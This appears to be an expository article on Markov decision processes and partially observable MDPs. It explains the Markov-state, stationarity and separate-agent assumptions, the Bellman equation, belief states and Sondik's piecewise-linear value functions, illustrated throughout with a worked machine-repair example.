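# What Markov decision processes assume: a Markov state, stationarity and an agent separate from its environment

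## What a Markov decision process is and what it takes for granted

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of an agent making a sequence of decisions in an environment that responds partly by chance. At each step the agent is in some state, picks an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. It tries to collect as much reward as possible over time. The model was developed in the 1950s in operations research, the applied mathematics of running factories, inventories and transport. Engineers now use it to design controllers, and economists use it to study saving and pricing. It is also the standard setting for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trial, error and reward. The model is named after the Russian mathematician Andrey Markov, who studied random processes whose future depends only on their present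 state.

Anyone who uses a Markov decision process makes three large assumptions. First, the state includes everything about the past that is relevant to the future. Second, the rules for state changes and rewards stay the same over time. Third, the agent is separate from the process and affects it only through its actions. This section starts with the mathematical definition because each assumption corresponds to a specific part of it.

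### The parts of the model

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, describes an agent and an environment that interact in discrete steps. A state, s, describes the situation when the agent makes a choice. An action, a, is one of the options open to the agent in that state. The steps need not all take the same amount of time, and an action can be as small as setting the voltage on a motor or as large as deciding to go to graduate school. A finite MDP, the case treated here, has finitely many states and actions.

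Two functions describe how the environment responds. The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that the next state is s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. The reward R(s, a) is the number the agent receives immediately, on average, for taking that action in that state. Rewards can be negative, in which case they act as penalties.

The discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much later rewards count. A reward that arrives k steps from now is multiplied by γᵏ, and the agent maximises the expected sum of these discounted rewards. If γ is below 1, the sum stays finite even if the process never ends. For example, a reward of 1 in every period forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), or 10 when γ is 0.9. If γ is 0, only the present step's reward counts.

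A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In general, it can depend on the full history of past states and actions, and it can randomise. A stationary policy depends only on the current state, not on the time, and a deterministic policy does not randomise. The value of a state under a policy is the expected discounted reward an agent collects by starting there and following the policy. The optimal value, V(s), is the highest value any policy can achieve from s.

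### The principle of optimality and the Bellman equation

Richard Bellman argued in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming* (1954), the printed version of an address to the American Mathematical Society, that a decision maker doesn't need to plan every later decision in advance. A rule is enough if it fixes each decision "in terms of the current state of the system". The alternative is to find the best policy by listing every possible sequence of decisions and comparing the results. Bellman pointed out that this becomes unmanageable even for a moderate number of stages, and he thought it virtually impossible when chance affects the outcome.

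Such a rule is sufficient because of the principle of optimality. In an optimal policy, whatever the first decision was, the remaining ones "must constitute an optimal policy with regard to the state resulting from" it. If the best route from Paris to Rome passes through Milan, the part after Milan must be the best route from Milan to Rome, because otherwise a better ending would improve the whole route. The problem then splits into choosing an action now and behaving optimally from whatever state it leads to.

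In his general statement of the problem Bellman had the agent maximise a function of the final state, though in some of his examples, such as a quantity divided again and again between two uses, returns arrive at every stage and the aim is to maximise their total. The modern finite version appears in the abstract of a 1962 paper by the statistician David Blackwell, which Celebratio Mathematica reproduces. It has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, an immediate income, transition probabilities and a discount factor, and Blackwell credits a 1960 book by Howard with having solved the problem. For that version the principle of optimality becomes the Bellman optimality equation:

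V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′) ]

The sum Σ runs over all possible next states s′. The brackets contain the reward for taking action a now plus γ times the average value of the next state, with each possible state weighted by its probability. The maximum is the largest value of this total over all actions. There is one such equation for each state, so a problem with n states gives n equations in n unknowns, and when γ is below 1 they have exactly one solution. Once V is known, the agent needs to look only one step ahead and take an action that attains the maximum, because V already accounts for later rewards.

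### A machine with a visible fault

A small example illustrates the equation. The example and its numbers are invented, though it is loosely derived from the machine-inspection problem in Bellman (1957), *A Markovian Decision Process*.

A workshop owns a machine that can make one item per period. The item is worth 10 if perfect and nothing otherwise. The machine is either good or faulty, and the owner can see which. A good machine makes a perfect item with probability 0.9, and a faulty machine does so with probability 0.4. A good machine that runs for a period turns faulty with probability 0.1, and a faulty machine stays faulty until somebody repairs it. Repair costs 5 and always leaves the machine good, but it takes one period, during which the machine makes nothing. The discount factor is 0.9.

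Running a good machine therefore earns 9 on average, running a faulty one earns 4, and repair earns −5. The Bellman equations are:

V(good) = the larger of 9 + 0.9 × [0.9 V(good) + 0.1 V(faulty)] and −5 + 0.9 V(good)

V(faulty) = the larger of 4 + 0.9 V(faulty) and −5 + 0.9 V(good)

We can guess that the owner should run a good machine and repair a faulty one. The maxima then drop out of the equations, leaving V(good) = 9 + 0.81 V(good) + 0.09 V(faulty) and V(faulty) = −5 + 0.9 V(good). Substituting the second equation into the first gives 0.109 V(good) = 8.55, so V(good) is about 78.4 and V(faulty) about 65.6. Running the faulty machine for one more period would give 4 + 0.9 × 65.6, or about 63.0, which is less than 65.6. Repairing a good machine would give about 65.6, which is less than 78.4. Neither change increases the value, so V(good) and V(faulty) solve the full equations and the guess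 was right.

With two states and two actions there are only four deterministic stationary policies, and their values are easy to compare.

| Policy | Value starting good | Value starting faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Run when good, repair when faulty | 78.4 | 65.6 |
| Always run | 66.3 | 40.0 |
| Repair when good, run when faulty | −50.0 | 40.0 |
| Always repair | −50.0 | −50.0 |

The top row is best in both columns, so the owner can follow the same plan from either starting point. Repair costs 9 now (5 for the work plus the 4 that the faulty machine would have earned), but it secures a machine worth about 12.8 more next period than a faulty one, or 11.6 more after discounting. For a less patient owner, with a discount factor below about 0.69, the best policy would be to run the faulty machine for ever.

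### Why the current state is enough

The owner could not earn more by using a more elaborate rule, such as one that counts past repairs, acts differently on odd days or chooses at random. A policy may respond differently to every history of states and actions, and by the tenth period there are 524,288 histories on paper, though many can never occur because a repair always works. Even so, for every finite MDP with a discount factor below 1, some deterministic, stationary policy is optimal from every starting state among all policies, including those that use the full history. The textbook chapter *Markov Decision Problems* credits the theorem to a 1965 paper by Blackwell.

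The chapter first argues informally that a policy needs only the current state. If two histories end in the same state, the transition probabilities and rewards from then on are identical, so whatever works after one history works equally well after the other. If a policy behaves differently after the two, one continuation is at least as good as the other, and the agent can use it in both cases without loss. Doing this for all histories leaves a policy that depends on the state alone.

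The full proof uses the Bellman equation. Putting any guess at the values into the right-hand side gives a new guess on the left. If we do this with two different guesses, the largest gap between them shrinks to at most γ times its previous size, because averaging over next states and taking a maximum cannot widen the gap, and multiplying by γ narrows it. This makes the operation a contraction, so repeating it makes every starting guess converge to V, the equation's only solution. An agent that always takes a maximising action then earns exactly V with a deterministic stationary policy.

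The remaining case is policies that depend on the history. After any history, the expected reward now plus γ times the expected V of the next state is at most the V of the present state, because V is the maximum over all actions. The expected reward in each period is therefore at most the present V minus γ times the expected V of the next state. Adding these bounds over all periods, with their discount weights, cancels every V except the first, so no policy can earn more than V(s) in expectation from s.

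Running the procedure on the machine also shows that the theorem depends on there being no deadline. Start from zero for both states. The first pass gives 9 for good and 4 for faulty, the second 16.7 and 7.6, the third 23.2 and 10.8, and the fourth 28.7 and 15.9. These are also the values of the machine to an owner who has one, two, three or four periods left before she closes the workshop. With three or fewer periods left, she should run a faulty machine and take the 4. With four or more, she should repair it. With a fixed end date, the best action depends on the time remaining as well as the state, but still not on anything else in the history.

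Other limits are more technical. Blackwell's abstract describes the undiscounted case, with γ equal to 1, as substantially harder. He showed that one deterministic stationary policy is optimal for all discount factors close enough to 1, a property that *Blackwell Optimality in Markov Decision Processes with Partial Observation* names after him. In the machine example, that policy is to repair faults, and it is optimal for any discount factor above 0.69. When states vary continuously, as stock levels and savings do, the theory for countable state spaces no longer applies, and *The Principle of Optimality in Dynamic Programming* (2023) warns that students tend to underestimate the difficulty.

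Known probabilities matter too. In a 1964 abstract, Blackwell considers someone who observes x and y and then picks an action, with income that depends only on y and the action. He found that letting the choice depend on x can sometimes help, but not if x and y come from a known distribution.

### The three assumptions

The equation can use s alone because it assumes a Markov state, meaning that the probability of each next state and reward, given the current state and action, does not depend on what happened earlier. Without this assumption, P, R and V would need the entire history in place of s. Sutton and Barto regard the condition as a restriction on the state and not on the process, so whoever builds the model must choose a state that includes enough information. "Good" is an adequate state for the machine only because a machine that has been repaired nine times fails no more often than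 a new one. The agent must also see the state before it acts, as the workshop owner does. If she could not see it, the equation would still describe the machine, but she would not know which state's line to use.

Stationarity is the assumption that P, R and γ do not change with time. It is why the same V can appear on both sides of the equation, and why a policy that ignores the date can be optimal. If the rules change with time, each date has its own value function, defined in terms of the next date's. Suppose the owner knows that on a certain day the price of a repair will rise permanently from 5 to 25. A repair is worth making only while it costs less than about 19.7, so she should repair every fault before that day and none from then on. No single rule of the form "when faulty, do this" is optimal throughout.

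The assumption of a separate agent enters the equation through "max over a". The agent appears only as the source of a, and P and R stay fixed while the maximum runs over the possible actions. The agent therefore affects the process only through the action it chooses. The probabilities and rewards that follow an action are the same whichever policy chose it, deciding uses up nothing in the environment, and nothing in the environment can change how the agent decides. Sutton and Barto's rule is that whatever the agent cannot change arbitrarily belongs to the environment, and they place the computation of the reward outside the agent for the same reason. The machine's owner fits this description well enough, since her thinking wears out no parts and a fault in the machine does not affect her judgement. She would fit it less well if her customers found out that she never repaired anything and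 began to pay less for every item, perfect or not, because the reward for running the machine would then depend on her whole policy.

Sutton and Barto name three requirements for solving the Bellman equation directly, and call them "rarely true in practice": accurate knowledge of the dynamics, enough computing power and states with the Markov property. Only the Markov property is part of the model, though the other two are often mentioned alongside it. If the owner did not know how often good machines turn faulty, she would still face an MDP, but she would have to learn about it as she went. Backgammon is also an MDP, though with about 10^20 positions it is far too large to solve by working through every state.

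Researchers have long disagreed about what to do when one of the three assumptions fails. Powell (2020), in *On State Variables, Bandit Problems and POMDPs*, argues that every properly modelled problem is Markovian, so an apparent failure means only that the modeller left something out of the state and should add it. Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, are among those who think some failures cannot be repaired this way, because an agent in the real world never returns to a state it has left and so cannot even estimate the average return it is supposed to maximise under the theory.

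## What counts as a Markov state

The first of the three assumptions, a Markov state, has an exact form. Write Sₜ, Aₜ and Rₜ for the state, action and reward at step t. The condition is

P(Sₜ₊₁, Rₜ₊₁ | Sₜ, Aₜ) = P(Sₜ₊₁, Rₜ₊₁ | S₀, A₀, R₁, …, Sₜ, Aₜ)

for every past that can occur. In the language of probability, the next state and reward are conditionally independent of the earlier past, given the present state and action. The past may still matter a great deal, but all of its influence has to pass through the present state. Because the equation holds at every step, an agent can chain it, and can predict rewards a hundred steps ahead as well from Sₜ as from the full record.

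Sutton and Barto, in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, place this restriction on the state and not on the process, and an example from physics shows why. Zuckerman (2015), in *Everything is Markovian; nothing is Markovian*, considers a particle that moves under friction and random collisions. If the state is only the particle's position, the Markov condition fails, because a particle that has just been moving right will probably keep moving right, and its current position does not show which way it was moving. If the state is position and velocity together, the condition holds. The particle behaves the same way in both cases, so whether the condition holds depends on how the modeller describes it.

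### The history as a state

The full history of an agent's past observations and actions is always a Markov state. Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate information state for approximate planning and reinforcement learning*, use this history h as the state of a black box that receives actions and random disturbances and returns observations and rewards. They assume no particular structure inside the box. If the agent takes action a and sees observation o, the state moves from h to the longer history (h, a, o), with the probability of o given h and a. Nothing else in the agent's past could improve that prediction, since h already contains everything the agent has seen and done. The Bellman equation therefore applies, and its solution is the best the agent can do.

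The paper calls using the full history as the state trivial, and treats it only as a baseline for better constructions. With two actions and two observations, there are about a million histories after ten steps and about a trillion after twenty, and each needs its own value. The Markov assumption is therefore a substantive one only when the state improves on the full history. To do that, the state must be small enough to compute with, it must recur so that what followed it before is evidence about what will follow it now, and the agent must be able to work it out from what it has seen.

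*Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (Sinha and Mahajan, 2024) spells out the last requirement. The agent computes each new summary from the old one, its latest action and the latest observation, so it can discard the full history. The simplest such summary is a window of the last few observations and actions. Game-playing programs often use one, and a language model's context window is similar. A window is easy to compute and always available, but it is not a Markov state in general, because an observation or action that has dropped out may still help predict what happens next.

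### Bellman's inspection problem

In the workshop example the owner could see whether her machine was faulty. Bellman's original problem of 1957 is harder because his machine has k separate sources of trouble, and a failure at any of them can be hidden. For each source he supposes a chance of a breakdown and a chance of a defective item, both of which depend on how many items the machine has successfully produced. The owner can examine a source before anything goes wrong, or wait for a defective item. After a defect she can attend to the immediate cause only, examine other sources as well, or fit new parts without looking.

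Bellman's state for this problem is a list of numbers (n₁, n₂, …, nₖ), where nᵢ is the number of items produced since somebody last examined source i. The list describes the owner's evidence about the machine rather than its actual condition, so two machines with the list (40, 12, 3) are in the same state even if one is sound and the other is about to break. An inspection that finds nothing wrong changes the state by resetting the count for that source to zero, even though it leaves every part as it was.

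The number of items made since the last examination is a Markov state if the owner examines the source after every defective item, because the record since then contains only good items and the count captures all its information. Otherwise the count may not be a Markov state. Suppose the fault is now invisible, and the owner has just inspected the machine, found it good and run it twice. The first item tells her nothing, because the machine was certainly good when it made it. If the second item is perfect, the machine is now good with probability 0.86 and the next item will be perfect with probability 0.83. If the second item is defective, those probabilities are 0.54 and 0.67, though the count is still 2. She needs to replace the count with the probability that the machine is good, which researchers call a belief state.

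Counts do suffice when production gives no clue to the machine's condition. The journal version of the Subramanian paper, *Approximate Information State*, discusses a maintenance problem that Eckles posed in 1968, in which a machine wears through a series of conditions and an operator may stop it and pay for an inspection. The machine's condition after the last inspection (and any repair), together with the time since, is a Markov state. To compute a belief state, such as the probability that the machine is good, the operator must know how fast machines wear, but the operator can read this pair from a logbook and a clock. An operator who doesn't know the wear rates could therefore run a standard learning algorithm on the pair and find the best policy by trial and error.

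Sutton and Barto write that some of what makes up a state can be based on memory or "even be entirely mental or subjective". Their example is an agent in the state of not being sure where an object is.

### An unknown probability

In *Dynamic Programming and Adaptive Processes* (1959), Bellman and Kalaba made knowledge an explicit part of the state. They studied problems where chance affects the outcome and the decision maker does not know the probabilities. Their state combines a point that describes the physical system with an "information pattern", the decision maker's current estimate of those probabilities. After each decision, the system moves to a new point, and the decision maker observes it and updates the estimate.

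In one example, a decision maker tries to keep a quantity u near zero. At each step u becomes a × u + r + v, where a is a known constant, r is a random disturbance, and v is a correction of limited size that the decision maker chooses. The disturbance is 1 with a fixed but unknown probability p, and 0 otherwise. The decision maker starts with a prior distribution over p and updates it by Bayes' rule after each disturbance.

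In principle the information pattern is a whole distribution, and a value function defined on distributions is impractical to tabulate. But after m ones and n zeros, the updated distribution depends only on m and n, so the state reduces to three numbers, (u, m, n). Ten disturbances can form 1,024 different sequences but only 11 pairs of counts. If all values of p were equally likely at the start, the probability that the next disturbance is a 1 is (m + 1)/(m + n + 2), which after seven ones and three zeros is two-thirds. The state then moves to (a × u + v + 1, m + 1, n) if the disturbance is a 1 and to (a × u + v, m, n + 1) if it is a 0, and the Bellman equation applies as usual.

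Someone who knew p would need only u as the state, because the disturbances are independent. The counts belong in the state only because the decision maker does not know p. Two people controlling the same system can therefore need different states, depending on whether they know p. The transition probabilities also mean something different when p is unknown. The two-thirds above is the decision maker's estimate, and it is wrong as a frequency if p is really 0.9. Bellman and Kalaba say explicitly that they treat the estimate as the actual distribution until they learn more.

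In Powell's more general account, a state may contain both things the agent observes perfectly and beliefs about things it can only estimate. In a pure learning problem, such as choosing which of several car designs to test next in a simulator, the state consists only of beliefs.

### When two histories can share a state

Bellman's counts and Bellman and Kalaba's both group different histories into one state. In general, two histories may share a state if every possible future has the same probability after either of them. The essay *Prediction Processes; Markovian (and Conceivably Causal) Representations of Stochastic Processes* (2016) works this out for processes without actions. In a series of fair coin tosses, every history gives the same probabilities for what follows, so there is one state. A process that repeats with period 7 has seven states. Splitting the states given by this rule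 adds detail that doesn't improve prediction, and merging them makes prediction worse. They are therefore the smallest set that predicts as well as the full history, and that set is essentially unique.

Once two histories u and v have been merged, no later event can make the difference between them matter again. Suppose the next observation is x. For any future F, "first x, then F" is also a possible future, so it has the same probability after u as after v, and so does x alone. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the probability of F after x, which is therefore the same whether x followed u or v. The two histories are still equivalent once x has been added to both. For systems that respond to actions, the same construction groups histories after which the system would respond identically to anything the agent might do.

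An agent that only has to maximize reward can merge even more. Subramanian and colleagues define an information state as a summary of the history that gives, for each action, the expected reward and the probabilities of the summary's next value. It doesn't have to predict everything the agent will observe. Suppose a robot works beside a screen showing random static. The robot observes the static, but the static affects neither its rewards nor the parts of the world that determine them, so its information state can ignore the screen. Similarly, if a system behaves symmetrically around a target and the reward depends only on the distance from it, positions 3 to the left and 3 to the right can be one state. Subramanian and colleagues prove that the best policy based on an information state is as good as the best policy based on the full history.

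Exact merging is rare outside textbooks, so the useful question is how much an agent loses by merging states that are merely similar. In an MDP this is known as state abstraction. *Approximate Information State* measures two errors, each in the worst case over all states and actions. The first, ε, is the gap between the true expected reward and the one that the merged model gives. The second, δ, is the gap between the true and modelled probabilities of the next merged state, which for a finite set of states means adding up the absolute differences. An agent that plans with the merged model and then acts in the real world loses at most

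2ε/(1 − γ) + γ × δ × span(r)/(1 − γ)²

compared with the best possible policy, where span(r) is the difference between the largest and smallest rewards. Roughly speaking, one factor of 1/(1 − γ) appears because an error in the rewards can repeat at every step. The transition term has a second factor because a wrong transition distorts all the rewards that come after it. An earlier bound by Abel and colleagues in 2016 had a third factor.

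In the earlier workshop example, a machine that had been through nine repairs was exactly as reliable as a new one. Suppose instead that it turns faulty with probability 0.11 per period, compared with 0.10 for a newer machine, and that the owner ignores the difference and calls both "good". The rewards are unaffected, so ε is 0. The probabilities of staying good and turning faulty are each off by 0.01, so the error δ is 0.02. Rewards run from −5 to 9, a span of 14. With γ at 0.9, the bound on her loss is 25.2, about a third of the machine's value of 78.

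Her actual loss is zero, because the best plan is still to run the machine when it is good and repair it when it is faulty, even though an old machine is worth about 77.4, a little less than she thinks. The bound has to cover the worst case, and it loosens quickly as γ approaches 1. At γ = 0.99 it is 2,772, more than three times the value of the machine. Bounds of this kind are more useful for identifying which errors are dangerous (errors about transitions, over long horizons) than for predicting the size of the loss.

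Since ε and δ can be measured, a program can also learn a summary of its history by adjusting the summary until both are small. Many reinforcement learning systems already train a neural network with memory to compress their history. Subramanian and colleagues noted in 2020 that such networks performed well on benchmarks but had no guarantee of how close they were to optimal.

### States made of predictions

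If histories that predict the same things count as the same state, the predictions themselves can serve as the state. *Predictive Representations of State* (Littman, Sutton and Singh, 2002) defines a test as a sequence of actions and observations, such as "take action a, see o, take action b, see q". The prediction for a test is the probability of seeing those observations if the agent takes those actions. A predictive state representation is a set of tests whose predictions determine the prediction for every other test.

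Their example has five positions in a row. The action "float" moves the system one place left or right with equal probability, but a move that would leave the row has no effect. The action "reset" sends the system to the rightmost position. The agent never sees the position. It sees 1 if it resets when the system is already in the rightmost position, and 0 otherwise. Two tests are enough here: "reset and see 1", and "float, see 0, then reset and see 1".

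| Floats since the last reset | Probability of a 1 on resetting now | Probability of a 1 on resetting after one more float |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 4 | 0.375 | 0.3125 |
| 5 | 0.3125 | 0.3125 |

The probabilities keep falling towards 0.2 as the system becomes equally likely to be in any state. Each row has a different pair of numbers, so the pair identifies how many floats there have been, and therefore everything the agent can know about what comes next. A window of recent events cannot do this, however long it is, because after enough floats it contains only floats and zeros, and two histories with different numbers of floats look alike.

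Updating the pair takes a nonlinear rule. The mathematics is much easier if the prediction for every other test has to be a weighted sum of the predictions for the chosen tests, but the example then needs five tests. Littman and colleagues proved that this linear version never needs more tests than the smallest hidden-state model of the same system has states. States made of predictions are attractive because the agent could check every component by experiment, whereas it never observes whether the system is in, say, position 3. The 2002 paper covers only prediction, without rewards, and leaves open whether an agent could learn such states from data more easily than hidden ones.

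According to the essay on prediction processes, researchers have independently invented variants of this idea at least six times, beginning with the philosopher Wesley Salmon in the 1960s, and the probabilist Frank Knight gave the most complete mathematical treatment in 1975.

### Whether the assumption is empty

Even if a Markov state always exists, the state that someone writes down for a model may not be Markov. Powell quotes the probabilist Erhan Çınlar, who wrote that any random process becomes Markovian if we enlarge its state space enough and ignore practical considerations. Powell goes further and counts nothing as a state unless it already holds all the necessary information. He also holds that any model of a real problem may be non-Markovian. These two views conflict less than they seem to, because the state used in a model can leave out some of the necessary information.

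A person can test that second claim. The owner who uses Bellman's count can look at every time the count was 2 and check whether perfect items followed more often when the previous item was perfect. If so, her state isn't Markov, even if some larger state is.

Zuckerman describes the same tension in molecular simulation. He says that practically all the physics that interests his field is Markovian if the state includes the positions and velocities of all particles. Researchers can't use such a state, so they divide space into bins and count how often a molecule moves from one bin to another. The sequence of bins is not Markovian, even when the underlying motion is. A particle that drifts at random along a line and has just entered bin 3 from bin 2 must be close to the boundary with bin 2, so it is more likely to go back than to cross to bin 4. Its previous bin therefore helps to predict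 its next one. Smaller bins reduce this effect, but they spread the same data over many more bins, and soon there are too few moves between any two bins to estimate a probability.

If the state is the complete history, the Markov property holds, but an agent can't learn the transition probabilities by repetition. To estimate P(s′ | s, a) from experience, the agent has to take action a in state s repeatedly and count how often each next state s′ follows. In a process that runs on without restarting, a complete history never occurs twice, so the agent gets only one observation from each state.

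Suppes (1986), in *Non-Markovian Causality in the Social Sciences with Some Theorems on Transitivity*, made a related objection for psychology and economics. He accepted that a person's past affects the present only through the current state of their brain, body and surroundings, but doubted that this helps. Physics succeeds with states because all hydrogen atoms are alike, so what we learn from one applies to the next. He thought it plausible that nothing comparable holds for people's memories and feelings.

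One of Suppes's own examples can be described with a smaller state than he supposed. He cites Milton Friedman's estimates of how American households' consumption depended on their income between 1905 and 1951, with weights of 0.29 on the current year's income and 0.19, 0.13, 0.09, 0.06 and 0.04 on the five years before. Suppes presents this as ordinary economics that is non-Markovian, with no apparent remedy. But the weights shrink by about a third each year, so if we take each year's income as given, a single running total can replace the whole past. To update it, we multiply last year's total by two-thirds and add this year's income. Suppes's doubt about individual people stands, since the two-thirds is an average over a population and may not fit any one household.

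An agent can learn even if its states never recur, as long as something else in its experience does. In Bellman and Kalaba's problem, the state (u, m, n) never recurs because m + n grows by one at every step. The decision maker can still learn p because the model specifies that every disturbance is drawn independently from the same distribution. Board games restart from the same position, so short histories recur across games. AIXI, an idealised agent that plans directly on complete histories, uses a prior over all computable environments to relate what it has seen to what it hasn't. Each case adds an assumption about how one part of experience resembles another, which the Markov property of the full history does not provide.

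## Decision processes with hidden states, from Åström and Sondik onward

Suppose the workshop owner can no longer see whether her machine is faulty and must judge from the items it makes. Researchers began to model problems like hers in the early 1960s. Monahan (1982), in *A Survey of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, credits the first explicit model to Drake (1962), in *Observation of a Markov process through a noisy channel*, an MIT thesis supervised by Ronald Howard, whose book had solved the version with a visible state. Howard pictured an MDP as a frog jumping between lily pads. Monahan pictured a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) as the same pond in fog, where the frog is not certain which pad it is on.

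Karl Johan Åström, a Swedish control engineer, formulated decision problems with hidden states at IBM's Nordic Laboratory in *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information* (1964), and then in a journal article, *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (1965). Monahan lists the article among the works that establish the field's central theorem, that the agent's belief about the hidden state is itself a Markov state. He credits Charlotte Striebel with proving, at about the same time, that this belief contains all the information an agent needs for its decisions in a wide class of control problems.

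### The belief update

Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define a POMDP as an MDP plus a finite set of observations and an observation function O(o | s′, a), the probability that the agent sees o after action a has taken the process to state s′. The agent knows P, R and O but never sees the state. An ordinary MDP is the special case in which each observation identifies the state.

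A belief state b gives each state s a probability b(s). Suppose the agent holds belief b, takes action a and sees o. Before it looks at o, it can work out how likely each next state is by adding up the ways of getting there, which gives Σ P(s′ | s, a) × b(s), summed over all present states s. Bayes' rule then weights each possibility by how well it predicts what the agent saw:

b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × b(s) / Pr(o | b, a)

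The denominator is the overall probability of seeing o. It equals the sum of the numerators over all s′, so dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

The workshop's machine makes an item first and wears afterwards, so the owner applies the two steps in the opposite order. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that a model in which the observation depends on the earlier state can be converted into theirs by enlarging the state space. Suppose the owner believes the machine is faulty with probability 0.10, which is right if she knew it was good one period ago and has run it once since. It now makes a defective item. A faulty machine does this with probability 0.6 and a good machine with probability 0.1, so the weights are 0.10 × 0.6 = 0.06 for faulty and 0.90 × 0.1 = 0.09 for good. The probability that the machine was faulty when it made the item is therefore 0.06/0.15, or 0.40.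 If it was good, it has since turned faulty with probability 0.1, so her belief for the next period is 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.1 = 0.46. After a perfect item, the same steps give 0.14.

| Items seen, starting from a belief of 0.10 | Probability that the machine is now faulty | Probability that the next item is perfect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| Perfect | 0.14 | 0.83 |
| Defective | 0.46 | 0.67 |
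| Perfect, perfect | 0.16 | 0.82 |
| Defective, perfect | 0.35 | 0.73 |
| Perfect, defective | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Defective, defective | 0.85 | 0.47 |

The last observation is not a Markov state. In two of the rows the latest item is perfect but the one before it differs, and the probability that the machine is faulty is 0.16 in one and 0.35 in the other. The number of defective items is not a Markov state either, because one defective and one perfect item give 0.35 in one order and 0.55 in the other. If every item is perfect, the belief settles at 0.18, where a period's wear raises the probability of a fault by as much as a perfect item lowers it.

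### Why the belief is a Markov state

The belief is an information state in the sense of the previous section, because any two histories that lead to the same belief b also lead to the same predictions. If the agent knew the hidden state s, the rest of the history would not help it predict the next state or observation, because the hidden process is Markov. The agent doesn't know s, so it averages over s with the weights b(s), which are the same after both histories. For a given action a, each observation o and each reward therefore has the same probability after either history. The next belief is also the same after the same action and observation, since the update uses only b, a and o.

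A POMDP is therefore an MDP whose states are beliefs, and it has a Bellman equation:

V(b) = max over a of [ Σ b(s) × R(s, a) + γ × Σ Pr(o | b, a) × V(b′) ]

The first sum runs over hidden states and the second over observations, and b′ is the belief that follows from b, a and o. A policy now gives an action for each belief and needs no other memory.

The most likely state is a poor substitute for the belief. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a robot that is almost certain it is in the northeast corner of either the fourth floor or the seventh. If it acts as if it were on the more likely floor, it will never stop to read a sign on the wall. Averaging the two positions is no better, because the result is a place where the robot can't be.

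If the state changes linearly, the disturbances and measurement errors follow normal distributions, and the costs are quadratic, the best controller only needs to estimate the mean of the state and act as if that estimate were exact. The lecture notes *Finite State Space Problems* contrast this well-known case with finite state spaces, where the controller has to work with the whole probability distribution over states.

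### Plans as straight lines

Even with two hidden states, the belief can be any number from 0 to 1, so nobody can solve the equation by listing V(b) for every belief. Dividing the range into steps works for two states, but the number of grid points grows quickly as states are added. Steps of 0.05 give 21 points for two states, 10,626 for five and about ten million for ten.

Richard Smallwood and Edward Sondik found an exact way round this in *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon* (1973), which grew out of Sondik's 1971 Stanford thesis. They showed that, when a fixed number of periods remain, V is piecewise linear and convex, meaning that its graph consists of straight segments that together curve upwards.

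We can see why by fixing a complete plan for the remaining periods, such as "run now, then repair if the item is defective, otherwise run to the end". The plan has one expected value if the machine is good at the start and another if it is faulty. If the owner's belief that it is faulty is b, the plan is worth (1 − b) times the first value plus b times the second. This is a straight line in b, and the two values that define it form the plan's vector. For each belief the owner picks the plan whose line is highest there, so V is the upper edge of a set of straight lines, which is always convex.

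The owner can compute the vectors backwards from the last period. With three or fewer periods left, she should run the machine whatever she believes, so only one vector is useful. With four periods left, two are useful. Running to the end is worth 28.7 if the machine is good and 13.8 if it is faulty, and repairing now is worth 15.9 in both cases. The two choices are worth the same when she believes the machine is faulty with probability 0.86, and above that she should repair it.

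To find the vectors for five periods, she pairs each possible action now with one of those two plans for each observation that could follow. Running can produce two observations, so it gives four combinations. Repairing produces no item, so it gives two.

| With five periods left | Value if good | Value if faulty | Best for beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run, then run to the end | 33.5 | 16.4 | below 0.48 |
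| Run, then repair only after a defective item | 32.5 | 17.5 | 0.48 to 0.78 |
| Repair, then run to the end | 20.9 | 20.9 | above 0.78 |
| Run, then repair only after a perfect item | 24.3 | 17.1 | none |
| Run, then repair whatever happens | 23.3 | 18.3 | none |
| Repair, then repair again | 9.3 | 9.3 | none |

The owner can discard the last three plans because longer plans will never need them. Repairing only after a perfect item is worse in both columns than repairing only after a defective one. No single plan is better in both columns than running and then repairing whatever happens, but at every belief at least one of the first three plans is better. Detecting this second kind of redundancy takes linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints.

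*Finite State Space Problems* proves by induction that the pattern holds at every step. The Bellman equation multiplies the value of each new belief by the probability of the observation that leads to it. That probability is also the denominator in Bayes' rule, so the two cancel. For each plan, this leaves a weighted sum of the old beliefs, which is linear.

Cancelling does not reduce the number of plans. The owner has 2 possible plans for one period, 6 for two, 42 for three, 1,806 for four and 3,263,442 for five. Discarding redundant plans at each step keeps the number manageable in her case, but is not guaranteed to in others. If one step needs m vectors, the next step back can need up to m raised to the number of observations, multiplied by the number of actions. With 3 actions, 10 observations and 5 vectors, that is about 29 million.

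### The price of information

Åström had already written about this curvature in *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete Stateinformation II* (1968), a report whose subtitle refers to the convexity of the loss function. Convexity matters because it means that free information can't make the owner worse off on average. If someone told her whether the machine is faulty, her belief would jump to 0 or to 1. The average of V over those two outcomes lies on a straight line between the ends of the curve, and a convex curve never rises above that line.

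The value of an inspection depends on what she already believes. With no deadline and a discount factor of 0.9, a machine she knows to be good is worth about 72.7, and one she knows to be faulty is worth about 60.4, because she repairs it at once. Suppose she believes the machine is faulty with probability 0.46, and an inspector can tell her the truth immediately, but only this once. With the inspection, her position is worth 0.54 × 72.7 + 0.46 × 60.4, or about 67.1 on average. Without it, her position is worth 64.7, so she should pay up to 2.4 for the inspection.

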